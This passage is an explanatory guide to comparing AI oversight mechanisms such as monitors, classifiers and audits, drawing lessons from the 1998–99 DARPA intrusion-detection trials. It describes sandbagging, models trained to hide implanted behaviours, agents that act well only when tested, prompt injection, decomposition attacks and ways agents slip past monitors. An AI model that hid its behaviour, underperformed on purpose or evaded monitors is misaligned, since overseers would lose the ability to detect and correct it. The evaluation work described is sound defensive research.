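# How to compare AI oversight mechanisms fairly

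## What is being compared, and why published scores cannot settle it

An AI oversight mechanism is any procedure that detects, blocks, alters or investigates what an AI system does in order to prevent harm. These mechanisms have become more important as language models have turned into agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, opening web pages and sending messages. No person can check every step, so other software, often a second model, does much of the checking. Published evidence seldom shows operators which mechanism works best, because developers tend to test only their own, on cases they picked and with a measure that suits it.

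### Four kinds of mechanism

A monitor reads an AI system's actions or reasoning and scores how suspicious they are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by the part of the record it reads, when it gives a score, and the function that turns text into a number. Most of the monitors in the paper are language models that rate an agent's work from 1 to 10 as it proceeds. To use the score, someone has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the monitor flags a case, and decide whether a flag leads to a human review or an immediate halt.

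A classifier is a model trained to return a verdict on a single input or output, either allowed or disallowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built at the AI company Anthropic to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These check the user's prompt and then keep checking the answer while the model writes it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, uses a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow a command before it runs, in place of a person clicking "approve". This is a general-purpose model given instructions, not one trained for sorting, but it can be compared as a classifier because it returns a verdict on single actions.

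A trusted editor is a weaker but trusted model that rewrites a stronger model's output before anyone uses it. It returns the rewritten output without a score or verdict, so a tester has to check whether the rewriting removed the harm and kept the useful part.

An audit investigates a model itself to find out whether it has a hidden or unwanted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 language models, and also trained the models not to admit to it. An investigating agent questioned each model over many turns and submitted up to ten candidate behaviours. A grading model then checked whether any of them matched the implanted one.

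Looking at a model across several runs can reveal things that no single run contains. Sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, may show only when someone sets two runs side by side. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives a ceiling for monitors that read one run. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of records that a well-behaved and a misbehaving system produce. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of record, cannot exceed

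½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. At 0, the best possible monitor does no better than a coin toss. In Xu's experiments, monitors that had to imagine a second run stayed at 50.4%, while the same rule applied to an actual second run reached 90.0%. A low score on such a property may reflect a weak monitor or merely an uninformative record.

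### The outcomes of a yes-or-no detector

A monitor with a threshold acts like a classifier, either flagging a case or letting it pass. Testing either one requires both harmful cases, which contain the harm in question, and benign cases, which don't contain it and are used to measure false alarms and lost usefulness. The table shows the four possible outcomes for an invented monitor that scored 100 harmful and 900 benign cases on a scale from 1 to 10.

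| Threshold | Harmful, flagged (true positives) | Harmful, missed (false negatives) | Benign, flagged (false positives) | Benign, passed (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 9 | 891 |
| 6 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 855 |

Two error rates follow from the counts. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a benchmark for monitors, define them in the usual way:

miss rate = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives)

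false-positive rate = false positives / (true negatives + false positives)

At a threshold of 8, the hypothetical monitor misses 20% of harmful cases and flags 1% of benign ones. At 6, both rates are 5%. Each pair of error rates is called an operating point. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses or add false positives, but never the reverse, so an improvement in only one error rate may just reflect a different threshold.

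Auto mode has two such operating points because it works in two stages. The first stage, a fast filter, on its own blocked 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter blocks. With both stages, auto mode blocked 0.4% of benign actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff among the 22 models they tried as monitors, where those with fewer misses mostly had more false alarms.

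The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every operating point by plotting the share of harmful cases caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate at each threshold. A perfect detector reaches the top left corner, and one that guesses stays on the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the plot to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

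If straight lines join the bottom left corner, the table's two operating points and the top right corner, the area under them (the AUC) is about 0.965. The AUC is attractive because nobody has to choose a threshold before computing it. But 0.926 of that area lies to the right of the 5% mark, at false-positive rates that an operator with a small review budget (the share of benign cases the operator is willing to have flagged) will never use. Two monitors with the same AUC can have very different true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

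### Two reports that nobody can rank

Suppose one developer reports that Mechanism A is "95% accurate", meaning that it gets 95% of all cases right, harmful and benign together. Another reports that Mechanism B "catches 80% at 1% false positives". A and B could be the same program at two settings, because both descriptions fit the monitor in the table. At a threshold of 6, it gets 95 + 855 = 950 of 1,000 cases right, and at a threshold of 8, it catches 80% of harmful cases with 1% false positives.

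Two monitors with the same accuracy could also be quite different programs. A monitor that caught only 50 of the 100 harmful cases and flagged no benign ones would be 95% accurate too. The same detector's accuracy can also change with the mix of cases. If A has an error rate of 5% on both harmful and benign cases, it is 95% accurate on any mix. B is more accurate than A on the table's mix, in which one case in ten is harmful, scoring 97.1%. But B is less accurate than A on a test set that is half harmful, as AutoMonitor-Bench is, where it scores 89.5%. In live use, the base rate, which is the share of all real cases that are harmful, is usually far lower than in either set. If the base rate is one in a thousand, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

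B's developer has at least given an operating point, but we still don't know which cases B was tested on or who made them. This matters because the same mechanism can score very differently on different cases. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues ran had an AUC of 0.96 when a malicious user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. When the harmful instruction instead reached the agent through a tool's output, the monitor's AUC was 0.52, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. Given the same record but told to rate the agent's current action, the same model had an AUC of 0.95 on the split-request attacks and 0.985 on the tool-output attacks. A reader who saw only the split-request scores would not have known how much the two sets of instructions differed on the other attacks. Results for guard models, which are classifiers built around a fixed list of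 safety categories, also depend on the cases. On the shared benchmark in *OwlSight* (2026), they fell furthest behind the paper's own monitor on questions about capability and trustworthiness, which their lists hardly cover.

Published miss rates for auto mode vary widely. Anthropic reports 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that deliberately left the permitted scope or the risk unclear, and found that 81.0% of the dangerous actions got through. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and see no contradiction. Later that year, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 7% for a hardened version against synthetic attacks, and warned against treating this as the miss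 rate on real traffic. All of these figures can be correct, and a competitor's 10% would look good or bad depending on which one a reader compared it with.

Sometimes the measures have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is close to a false-positive rate if nearly all that traffic is benign. For robustness, they count high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries from paid attackers. An attack counts as a vulnerability if it draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate was 0.0187 for an earlier design and 0.0089 for its replacement. These numbers relate successes to attackers' effort and cannot be converted into a miss rate. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's monitor for internal coding agents flagged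 every interaction that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but the miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful interactions both the monitor and the employees overlooked.

Medicine has the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) explains that a test's accuracy varies with the setting and with how doctors use the test. As a result, if researchers studied two tests in different groups of patients, no one can tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the tests or from the patients (Leeflang and Reitsma, 2018, *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*). A difference in scores between A and B could also come from the attackers.

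### Three questions a comparison may answer

"Which mechanism is better?" can mean three things, and each needs a different test.

We can test which mechanism detects better by running both on the same cases and comparing their misses at the same false-positive rate. The medical equivalent is to give the same patients both tests and a reference standard, which Leeflang and Reitsma consider the design least open to bias. Anthropic ran a paired experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the organisers replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The pairing is sound, and the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. But every replaced command was dangerous, so the experiment compared only miss rates, and a program that blocked everything would have scored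 100%. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own at stake.

Which detector gives the better deployed system depends on what surrounds it. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false positive leads to one retry. The same false-positive rate would be far more disruptive if every block ended the session. Coverage also matters. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never went to the classifier, by design. The miss rate was 81.0% overall but 70.3% on the actions the classifier checked. A comparison should also include running costs. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

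A component that works well alone can also fail to improve the whole system. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which exposed a hidden behaviour when run alone often did not help the investigating agent, which used them too little or could not separate useful results from noise. The right test is therefore to run the complete system once with each mechanism and measure the harm that occurs and the work that gets done. Anthropic has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups may have differed in users and tasks, and both figures leave out sessions the pipeline did not flag.

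**Which adds most to the defences already in place?** A strong detector adds nothing if it catches only what the others catch. For example, the table's monitor at a threshold of 8 misses 20 of 100 harmful cases. A new detector that catches the same 80 adds nothing, while one that catches only 30, including 15 of the 20 misses, brings the total to 95. The testers' experiment provides real counts for the same calculation. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. If a refusal from either is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than auto mode stops alone, and 76 points more than human review stops alone.

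When mechanisms are combined, their joint error rates depend on the rule for combining results. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a set of recommendations for medical test studies, distinguishes an "OR" rule, under which one positive result is enough, from an "AND" rule, under which all must be positive. OR lowers the miss rate but produces more false positives, and AND does the reverse. The recommendations also suggest considering whether to drop one of two tests whose results are strongly correlated. The standard a mechanism must meet also depends on its place in the sequence. Korevaar and colleagues point out that a triage test, which decides who needs a further, costlier test, can still be useful with a false-positive rate of 70% if it misses only one case in a thousand. That false-positive rate would be far too high if the test were meant to replace the costlier one. Evaluating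 a mechanism as an addition therefore requires testing the existing defences with and without it, on cases that include some they miss.

A comparison then goes through these steps, in this order:

1. Choose one of the three questions and name the decision that depends on the answer.
2. Write down the threat model (who may cause harm, what they control and know, and what counts as harm), and settle what counts as one case and as a detection.
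3. Collect harmful and benign cases, and check that nothing in the way they were made gives the harmful ones away.
4. Fix the attack policy, the procedure that produces the harmful cases.
5. Give every mechanism the same cases and comparable information, computing power and tuning.
6. Set thresholds on separate data to a shared review budget.
7. Measure lost usefulness along with prevented harm.
8. Work out how uncertain the difference is, and publish the counts behind it.

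## What went wrong in the 1998 and 1999 DARPA trials of intrusion detectors

Computer security researchers faced the same difficulties in the 1990s with intrusion detectors, programs that search network traffic or a computer's own records for signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the first large shared tests of these programs with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes three earlier tests. The first two covered only two or three detectors and four types of attack, and the third compared ten commercial products but did not measure false alarms on normal traffic. The DARPA trials measured both detections and false alarms, and the organisers released the data, which let other researchers find the mistakes.

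### How the trials worked

The organisers wanted to test every detector on the same traffic. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. The first, recording a working network during live attacks, would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network. The second, removing private details from recorded traffic and then adding attacks, would have required checking every email and file transfer. The added attacks might also have left artefacts, which are traces of how the test data was made that a detector could use to succeed without detecting harm. The organisers therefore chose the third, which was to build a private network and simulate the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet.

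On this network, programs imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed copies of real web sites and logged in to remote computers. A few physical machines posed as thousands. Some emails consisted of generated text that matched the word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages. Against this background, the organisers launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types, which fell into four categories:

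- probes, which scan a network for weak points
- denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a machine or a service
- remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine
- user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers.

Six research groups took part in 1998. They received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, which they used to tune their detectors, and then two weeks of unlabelled test traffic. Each group ran its detector on the test traffic and returned a list of network sessions (single exchanges between two machines, such as fetching a web page) with a score for each. The organisers used these scores to draw ROC curves, but put false alarms per day on the horizontal axis instead of the false-positive rate.

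The 1999 trial was larger in most respects. Eight groups entered 18 detectors, and the test included more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The organisers added a Windows NT machine, attacks from inside the base, and stealthy versions of older attacks. They also simplified the scoring. An alert had to give only a time and the victim's address, and it counted as a detection if it came during an attack on that machine or within 60 seconds of one.

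### What the detectors caught and missed

The best detector in 1998 caught about 75% of the 120 attacks in the test data, with fewer than two false alarms a day. By category, the best detectors caught almost 97% of probes and 65% of denial-of-service attacks, but none caught more than 35% of remote-to-local attacks.

Detection depended even more on whether the type of attack had appeared in the training weeks. At ten false alarms a day, the two best detectors in each category averaged detection rates between 63% and 93% on familiar types, but less than 25% on new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. Almost every detector missed an attack that sent one user about 10,000 identical emails within a few seconds, which should have been easy to spot.

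The 1999 trial concentrated on new attacks for this reason, and the gap remained. At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. Lippmann and colleagues also estimated what all 18 detectors could have achieved together. For each attack type, they took the detector that caught the most instances and ignored its false alarms. Even then, 21 of the 58 types got through at least half the time, and ten got through every time:

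| Category | Attack types that every detector missed in 1999 |
|---|---|
| Probe | ipsweep (stealthy), queso (new), resetscan (stealthy) |
| Denial of service | selfping (new), warezclient (old) |
| Remote to local | ncftp (new), sshtrojan (new), snmpget (old) |
| User to root | perl (stealthy), sqlattack (stealthy) |

The groups then investigated why their detectors had missed attacks. Some detectors never examined the router-management protocol that the snmpget attack used. The selfping attack crashed a machine through a command typed during a remote login, so a network detector could find it only by reconstructing the login session and reading the commands. The detectors missed slow probes because their rules reacted only to fast ones.

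No detector was best at everything. Detectors that read network traffic did best on probes and denial-of-service attacks. On the Solaris computer, three detectors that read the machine's own audit records caught all 11 user-to-root attacks. A single overall ranking would have hidden how well the two kinds complemented each other.

### McHugh's critique

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a long critique of the trials, mainly the 1998 one. He considered them the only large attempt at an objective comparison, but doubted that the results would hold on a real network.

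McHugh's most serious objection was to the background traffic. A detector's false alarms come from benign traffic, so a measured false-alarm rate means little unless that traffic resembles real traffic. The organisers said theirs was similar to traffic on Air Force bases, but McHugh found no published analysis or experiment showing that a detector would raise similar false alarms on both. Real networks carry many harmless malformed packets (packets are the small blocks in which data travel) and sudden floods of packets from badly written software. A detector may mistake these for attacks, and as far as McHugh could tell, the simulation left them out. A small pilot study could have checked this before the trial, but he found no sign of one.

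The simulated base also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated the data rate on four of the training days and got between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second. A single building at Portland State University with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second, and the university's engineering school, with about 1,000 machines, averaged about 10 megabits per second.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The training and test data together contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common in practice. The mix affects any overall detection rate, and McHugh reports that DARPA wanted a single figure for comparing systems. A hypothetical detector might catch 97% of probes, 65% of denial-of-service attacks, 70% of user-to-root attacks and 35% of remote-to-local attacks,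 roughly the best 1998 result in each category. On the 1998 test mix, it would catch 66% of all attacks. If probes made up 80% of attacks and the other categories kept their relative proportions, it would catch 90%.

Nearly all the attacks apart from scans hit a handful of machines. McHugh counted 45 test attacks against one Solaris computer, 28 and 12 against two others, 10 against a simulated Linux machine and 5 against the router. A group that noticed this during training could have told its detector to ignore the other machines on the base. This would have removed many false alarms without making the detector any better. The rules seemed to allow this, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing it.

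The developers also ran their own detectors. The organisers chose this arrangement to avoid learning how to configure each one. The test data was unlabelled, so the groups could not look up the answers. But each group adapted the data to its own system, and some examined only certain protocols or attack types. Differences in effort and skill could therefore have affected the scores, and McHugh found no discussion of this in the organisers' papers.

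McHugh's last major complaint was that the baseline was a straw man. The organisers compared the research detectors with their own simple program, which counted appearances of 30 suspicious keywords in each session. They described its method as similar to that of many commercial products. It caught fewer than 30% of user-to-root attacks even at 500 false alarms a day, while the two best research detectors caught 60% to 70% at fewer than four. But no commercial product took part, and McHugh thought the products the organisers cited were considerably more sophisticated than the baseline.

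The organisers had some evidence that keyword detectors performed badly. In a parallel trial, a government-built one raised more than 3,000 false alarms a day and caught about 5% of attacks. However, Lippmann and colleagues also report that after they added new keywords to their own baseline and trained it on the labelled data, it did about as well as the two best research detectors on user-to-root attacks. Much of the original gap therefore arose because only the research detectors had been tuned.

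McHugh also objected to how the organisers obtained scores for their curves. Many detectors answered only yes or no, which produces one operating point. For 1999, the organisers asked for graded scores. In one discussion, someone suggested that a detector looking for a four-step attack could report 0.25 after the first step, 0.5 after the second, and so on. McHugh replied that this was like recognising "acbd" as "abcd" with 50% confidence. Seeing half the steps of an attack does not make an attack 50% likely, because harmless activity may often begin the same way.

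### What counts as one case

The denominator of a false-positive rate depends on the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one case. McHugh's rule is that the unit should be the body of information the detector examines before deciding whether to raise an alarm. The unit is a packet for a detector that checks each packet separately, a session for one that follows an exchange from start to finish, and a file for one that looks for altered files on a disk.

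The choice can change a score enormously. Suppose that three detectors, one of each type, all raise 66 false alarms a day on the same network. The 1998 test data contained about 66,000 normal sessions a day. If we assume 20 packets per session and 20,000 files to check each night, the results are as follows:

| Unit of analysis | Benign units per day | False-positive rate | False alarms a day at a rate of 0.1% |
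|---|---|---|---|
| Packet | 1,320,000 | 0.005% | 1,320 |
| Session | 66,000 | 0.1% | 66 |
| File | 20,000 | 0.33% | 20 |

All three create the same amount of work for the person who checks the alarms, but the packet detector's rate looks 66 times lower than the file detector's. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms, and McHugh pointed out that someone needed to specify what the 0.1% was a percentage of. Even a rate that sounds low can produce far more false alarms than true ones. In his example, a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of which concern real intrusions. If it catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms.

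Scoring every detector by the same unit also causes problems. In 1998, the organisers scored everything by session, which suited some detectors better than others. An attack might extend over several sessions and become recognisable only in the last. As McHugh read the rules, a detector could not then go back and mark the earlier sessions. If a detector filters out all traffic of a kind it considers harmless, testers must also decide whether each discarded packet counts as a correct decision. Counting them makes the false-positive rate much lower, although the alarms are the same. McHugh suggested that detectors might report their decisions not to raise an alarm as well as their alarms, so that testers could work out the denominators.

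AI oversight has the same problem when a classifier checks single messages and a monitor reads whole sessions. Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of benign messages and the monitor flags 1% of benign sessions. If a session contains 50 messages and the classifier's errors are independent, the classifier raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of benign sessions. That is almost five times the monitor's rate, even though the original percentages make the classifier look ten times better. If the classifier's errors cluster in a few sessions, the figure will be lower, so testers need to count the affected sessions directly.

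### False alarms per day

The organisers had a background in word spotting, the automatic detection of chosen words in speech, and took their measure of false alarms per day from it. McHugh traced the measure to 1970s reports by Verbex, a speech-recognition company. Stephen Moshier, one of its founders, told him that the military customer believed a user could cope with alarms up to a certain average rate and would be overwhelmed above it. The measure therefore described the user's capacity and was never meant to describe the detector alone.

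On a network, the number of false alarms per day depends on two things:

false alarms per day = false-positive rate × benign sessions per day

Suppose Detector A flags 0.01% of benign sessions. On the simulated base, with 66,000 sessions a day, it raises 6.6 false alarms a day, below the organisers' usual mark of ten. On a network with the same kinds of traffic but 660,000 sessions a day, the same detector raises 66 and so looks ten times worse.

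Comparing detectors on different networks can reverse their ranking. If Detector B flags only 0.005% of benign sessions but its developer tests it on the busier network, it raises 33 false alarms a day. B then looks five times worse than A on the quiet base, although it makes half as many mistakes per session. McHugh noted that changing the timestamps alone could produce any false-alarm figure from the same data. He estimated that traffic at megabit rates might raise the 1998 figures by a factor of 10 to 100.

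The detection rates also depend on traffic, because the organisers usually reported them at ten false alarms a day. To stay within that limit on the busier network, A's operator would have to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate fell from 0.01% to about 0.0015%, and A would then probably miss more attacks. A site with more traffic than the test network should therefore expect to detect less than the 72% of old attacks reported at ten false alarms a day.

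Daily counts are still useful to whoever handles the alarms. The organisers considered a detector almost unusable above hundreds of false alarms a day, because analysts would spend hours dismissing them and stop believing the alerts. McHugh accepted such figures if they came with the traffic rate and other assumptions, but thought that total alerts, true and false, or hours of operator time might measure the workload better. For a comparison, it makes sense to report the false-positive rate first and then multiply it by the volume a particular operator expects.

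### Artefacts in the simulated traffic

McHugh had argued that nobody had shown the background traffic to be realistic. Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that some of it was unrealistic. They focused on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Unrealistically regular background traffic makes those departures much too easy to detect.

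To demonstrate the problem, they built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examined only one byte of the first packet of each incoming connection. During training on an attack-free week, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred. During testing, it raised an alarm whenever a new value appeared, unless another new value had appeared in the previous 60 seconds.

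The best version read the third byte of the sender's network address and had no information about what the sender was doing. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks, well within the limit of 100. That was close to the results of the top four systems in the original 1999 trial, which caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

Mahoney and Chan then compared the simulated traffic with traffic from a server in their own university department, which they had recorded mostly in 2002. The differences were large:

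| Feature of incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Different addresses that opened connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different values of the "time to live" counter | 9 | 177 |
| Different browsers and other web programs named in requests | 5 | 807 |
| Packets with checksum errors (TCP and ICMP, two common protocols) | none | about 0.02% |

Public web servers routinely get visitors from new addresses, but in the simulation the same few addresses kept returning, so a new address usually meant an attack. Attacks could also be recognised by the "time to live" counter, which drops by one each time a packet passes through a router. In earlier work, the researchers had noticed that the counter was one lower in hostile packets than in background packets. They attributed this to the organisers generating attacks and normal traffic on different physical machines.

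To fix this, Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation. They took recordings of their university server that were as long as the simulated training and test periods, and shifted the timestamps so that the server appeared to belong to the base. The one-byte detector that had caught 79 attacks now caught none and raised no false alarms, because every value of the byte in the test data had already appeared in training. Another version, which used the "time to live" counter, went from 24 detections and four false alarms to five detections and 43 false alarms. Mahoney and Chan also tried five serious anomaly detectors, which caught fewer attacks on the mixed traffic, but for more plausible reasons.

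Mixing in real traffic leaves some problems unsolved. The attacks were still simulated, and real traffic hides an artefact only if it varies in the same respect. Real traffic also makes the labels less certain. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in theirs by hand, and there may have been attacks that they did not recognise. Using real traffic also brings back the privacy problem that had led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate it. The one-byte detector may be the more useful contribution, since anyone can easily run such a check before publishing a benchmark. The test data need repair if a program scores well when its input contains no evidence of the harm.

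### The case for the trials

The organisers wanted to show researchers where their systems were weak, as DARPA's yearly speech recognition tests had done, and to create data that many groups could share. They were not trying to help anyone choose a product. They had some success at both aims. More than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data by the time of the 1999 report, and a data-mining contest, KDD Cup 99, reused some of it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* is still online. Mahoney and Chan could find the artefacts only because the data were public. Similar faults would probably have gone unnoticed if each developer had kept its test traffic private.

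The organisers also did more to make the traffic realistic than McHugh could find in the published record. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) lists ten features of the traffic that resembled measurements from an Air Force base, including the number of connections per day, the variation over the day and how often users mistyped their passwords. The low volume also matched the base and kept the files small enough to send over the internet.

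They also adjusted the words in emails, login sessions and file transfers so that the Air Force's own detector, ASIM, would raise about as many false alarms as it did in real use. McHugh had asked for this kind of check, but it covered only one detector. ASIM looked for keywords, whereas the artefacts that Mahoney and Chan found were mostly in addresses and packet headers. Matching ASIM's false alarms therefore didn't show that the traffic was realistic for detectors that used addresses and headers.

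Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged that the simple network did not represent an Air Force base and that false-alarm rates might not carry over to real sites. They planned to check the rates of a few good detectors on real traffic. They defended the finding about missed attacks more firmly, arguing that it depended little on the test's details. If a detector doesn't read the protocol an attack uses, it will miss the attack on any network. McHugh agreed that the detectors were very poor at finding new attacks, but thought researchers could have learned this with much less work. Some participants had told him that a third to a half of their total effort went on evaluation tasks that brought them little or no benefit.

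The organisers made several changes in 1999 to address complaints about the first trial. They supplied two weeks of attack-free traffic for training anomaly detectors, which in 1998 had to learn "normal" behaviour from traffic that included attacks. They wrote down the base's security policy, because whether an action is an intrusion depends on what the rules allow. They also asked the groups to explain their misses and false alarms, which McHugh considered a substantial improvement. Many misses were easy to fix, since the groups had concentrated on methods and left out known attack patterns. The false alarms were more worrying, because the groups attributed many of them to a real overlap between normal and hostile traffic.

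The simpler scoring made matters worse by removing the list of sessions, which had been the only common denominator. That left false alarms per day as the only measure of false alarms, so nobody could convert the 1999 results into false-positive rates.

### Requirements for testing AI oversight

Each fault in the DARPA trials has a counterpart in tests of monitors, classifiers and other oversight mechanisms.

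| Fault in the DARPA trials | Requirement for a test of AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Nobody showed that simulated traffic caused realistic false alarms. | Run every mechanism on some real benign sessions too, and compare its false-positive rates on real and synthetic cases. |
| Simulated traffic was too regular, so irrelevant details gave attacks away. | Try crude detectors that cannot see the harm, such as one that uses only text length or formatting. If they succeed, repair the data. |
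| Detectors made decisions about packets, sessions or files. | State the unit of analysis for each mechanism, and convert results to a common unit, such as the session, by counting. |
| False alarms per day depended on the volume of traffic. | Report the false-positive rate and its denominator, then work out the daily workload for a stated volume. |
| The attack mix was unrealistic, which distorted overall detection rates. | Report the miss rate for each type of harm, and state the mix behind any overall figure. |
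| Attacks hit only a handful of machines. | Spread harmful cases across the same tasks, tools and users as benign ones. |
| Developers ran and tuned their own detectors. | Have one independent team run all the mechanisms, or publish each developer's settings and tuning effort. |
| An untuned keyword counter stood in for commercial products. | Include a mechanism that operators really use, and tune it as carefully as the others. |
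| The 1998 trial had no written security policy. | Write down what the AI system may do before anyone labels a case as harmful. |

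## Agreeing on the threat and on what counts as a detection

Testers need a written security policy, which the 1998 trial lacked, to know which actions an AI system may take. They also need to agree on who might cause harm and how early a mechanism has to detect it. If two developers decide these things differently, their mechanisms can get very different scores on the same transcripts.

### Six fields of a threat model

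*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a threat by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. A comparison of oversight mechanisms needs much the same information, plus a deadline:

- who causes the harm
- what they control
- what they know about the mechanism
- how often they may try
- what harm counts
- by when someone must stop it.

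Leaving any of these open gives some kind of mechanism an advantage. The harm may come from the user, from an outside party whose text reaches the agent through a web page or an email, or from the AI system itself. A classifier that reads only users' prompts can do well against malicious users, but it can't catch an agent that misbehaves on its own after a harmless prompt. Audits examine the model and not its users, so they can't catch malicious users. The survey calls a misaligned agent an "agentic insider threat" and concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect one. This conclusion follows from its definition, under which such an agent behaves correctly whenever someone tests it. Adopting that definition rules out audits before anyone runs one, so the threat model should specify whether the AI system can tell a test from real use.

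It matters what the attacker controls, because a mechanism looks better when nobody can tamper with what it reads. In a small experiment by Pramod and colleagues, a model that could only reword parts of recorded transcripts got at most 5 of 40 past a monitor. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent is the adversary and writes its own actions, and a monitor never caught 20 of 40 attacks. The gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of control, because the SLEIGHT-Bench monitor had to keep its false-positive rate at 1%. But a monitor that relies on the agent's explanations clearly benefits if the threat model treats them as honest.

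If testers don't specify what attackers know, they will probably use attacks written without knowledge of the mechanism. This favours fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands, which an attacker who has seen the list can avoid. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on their own benchmark is no evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary, because its attacks don't react to the monitor. Testers decide separately how to generate attacks, but they first have to specify in the threat model what the attacker knows.

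The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than the miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and its errors are independent. An attacker who can try 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one request through. If the operator suspends an account after its first flag, that chance falls to 5%, because the first attempt has to succeed. Both arrangements get the same score on a test with one attempt per attacker, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of suspension or the extra harm from its false positives.

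Leaving the definition of harm open favours the mechanism whose own categories happen to resemble the test set's. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections, which are instructions that an outside party hides in text the agent will read. Its false-positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. The paper's explanation is that a list of harmful content only partly covers an agent breaking its operator's policy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that definitions also vary between datasets. To get around this, they built a benchmark of 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories.

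Without a deadline for detection, a comparison favors oversight mechanisms that read the complete transcript, since it contains the most evidence. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) marked the last step at which an intervention could still prevent the harm, and compared 14 monitors. One monitor, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, flagged 43.7% of unsafe transcripts overall but only 24.4% by that step.

### A benchmark with two threats

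Pramod and colleagues put two threats into one format. One is the decomposition attack, in which a malicious user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The other is prompt injection, which here arrives in a tool's result, such as an email the agent has opened. The attacker and what the attacker controls differ between the two, but the agent carries out the harm in both, so the researchers score monitors on whether they notice what the agent does.

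The benchmark has 6,219 transcripts:

- 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks, each made up of several requests
- 582 harder versions of the harmful tasks, with innocent requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses to go on
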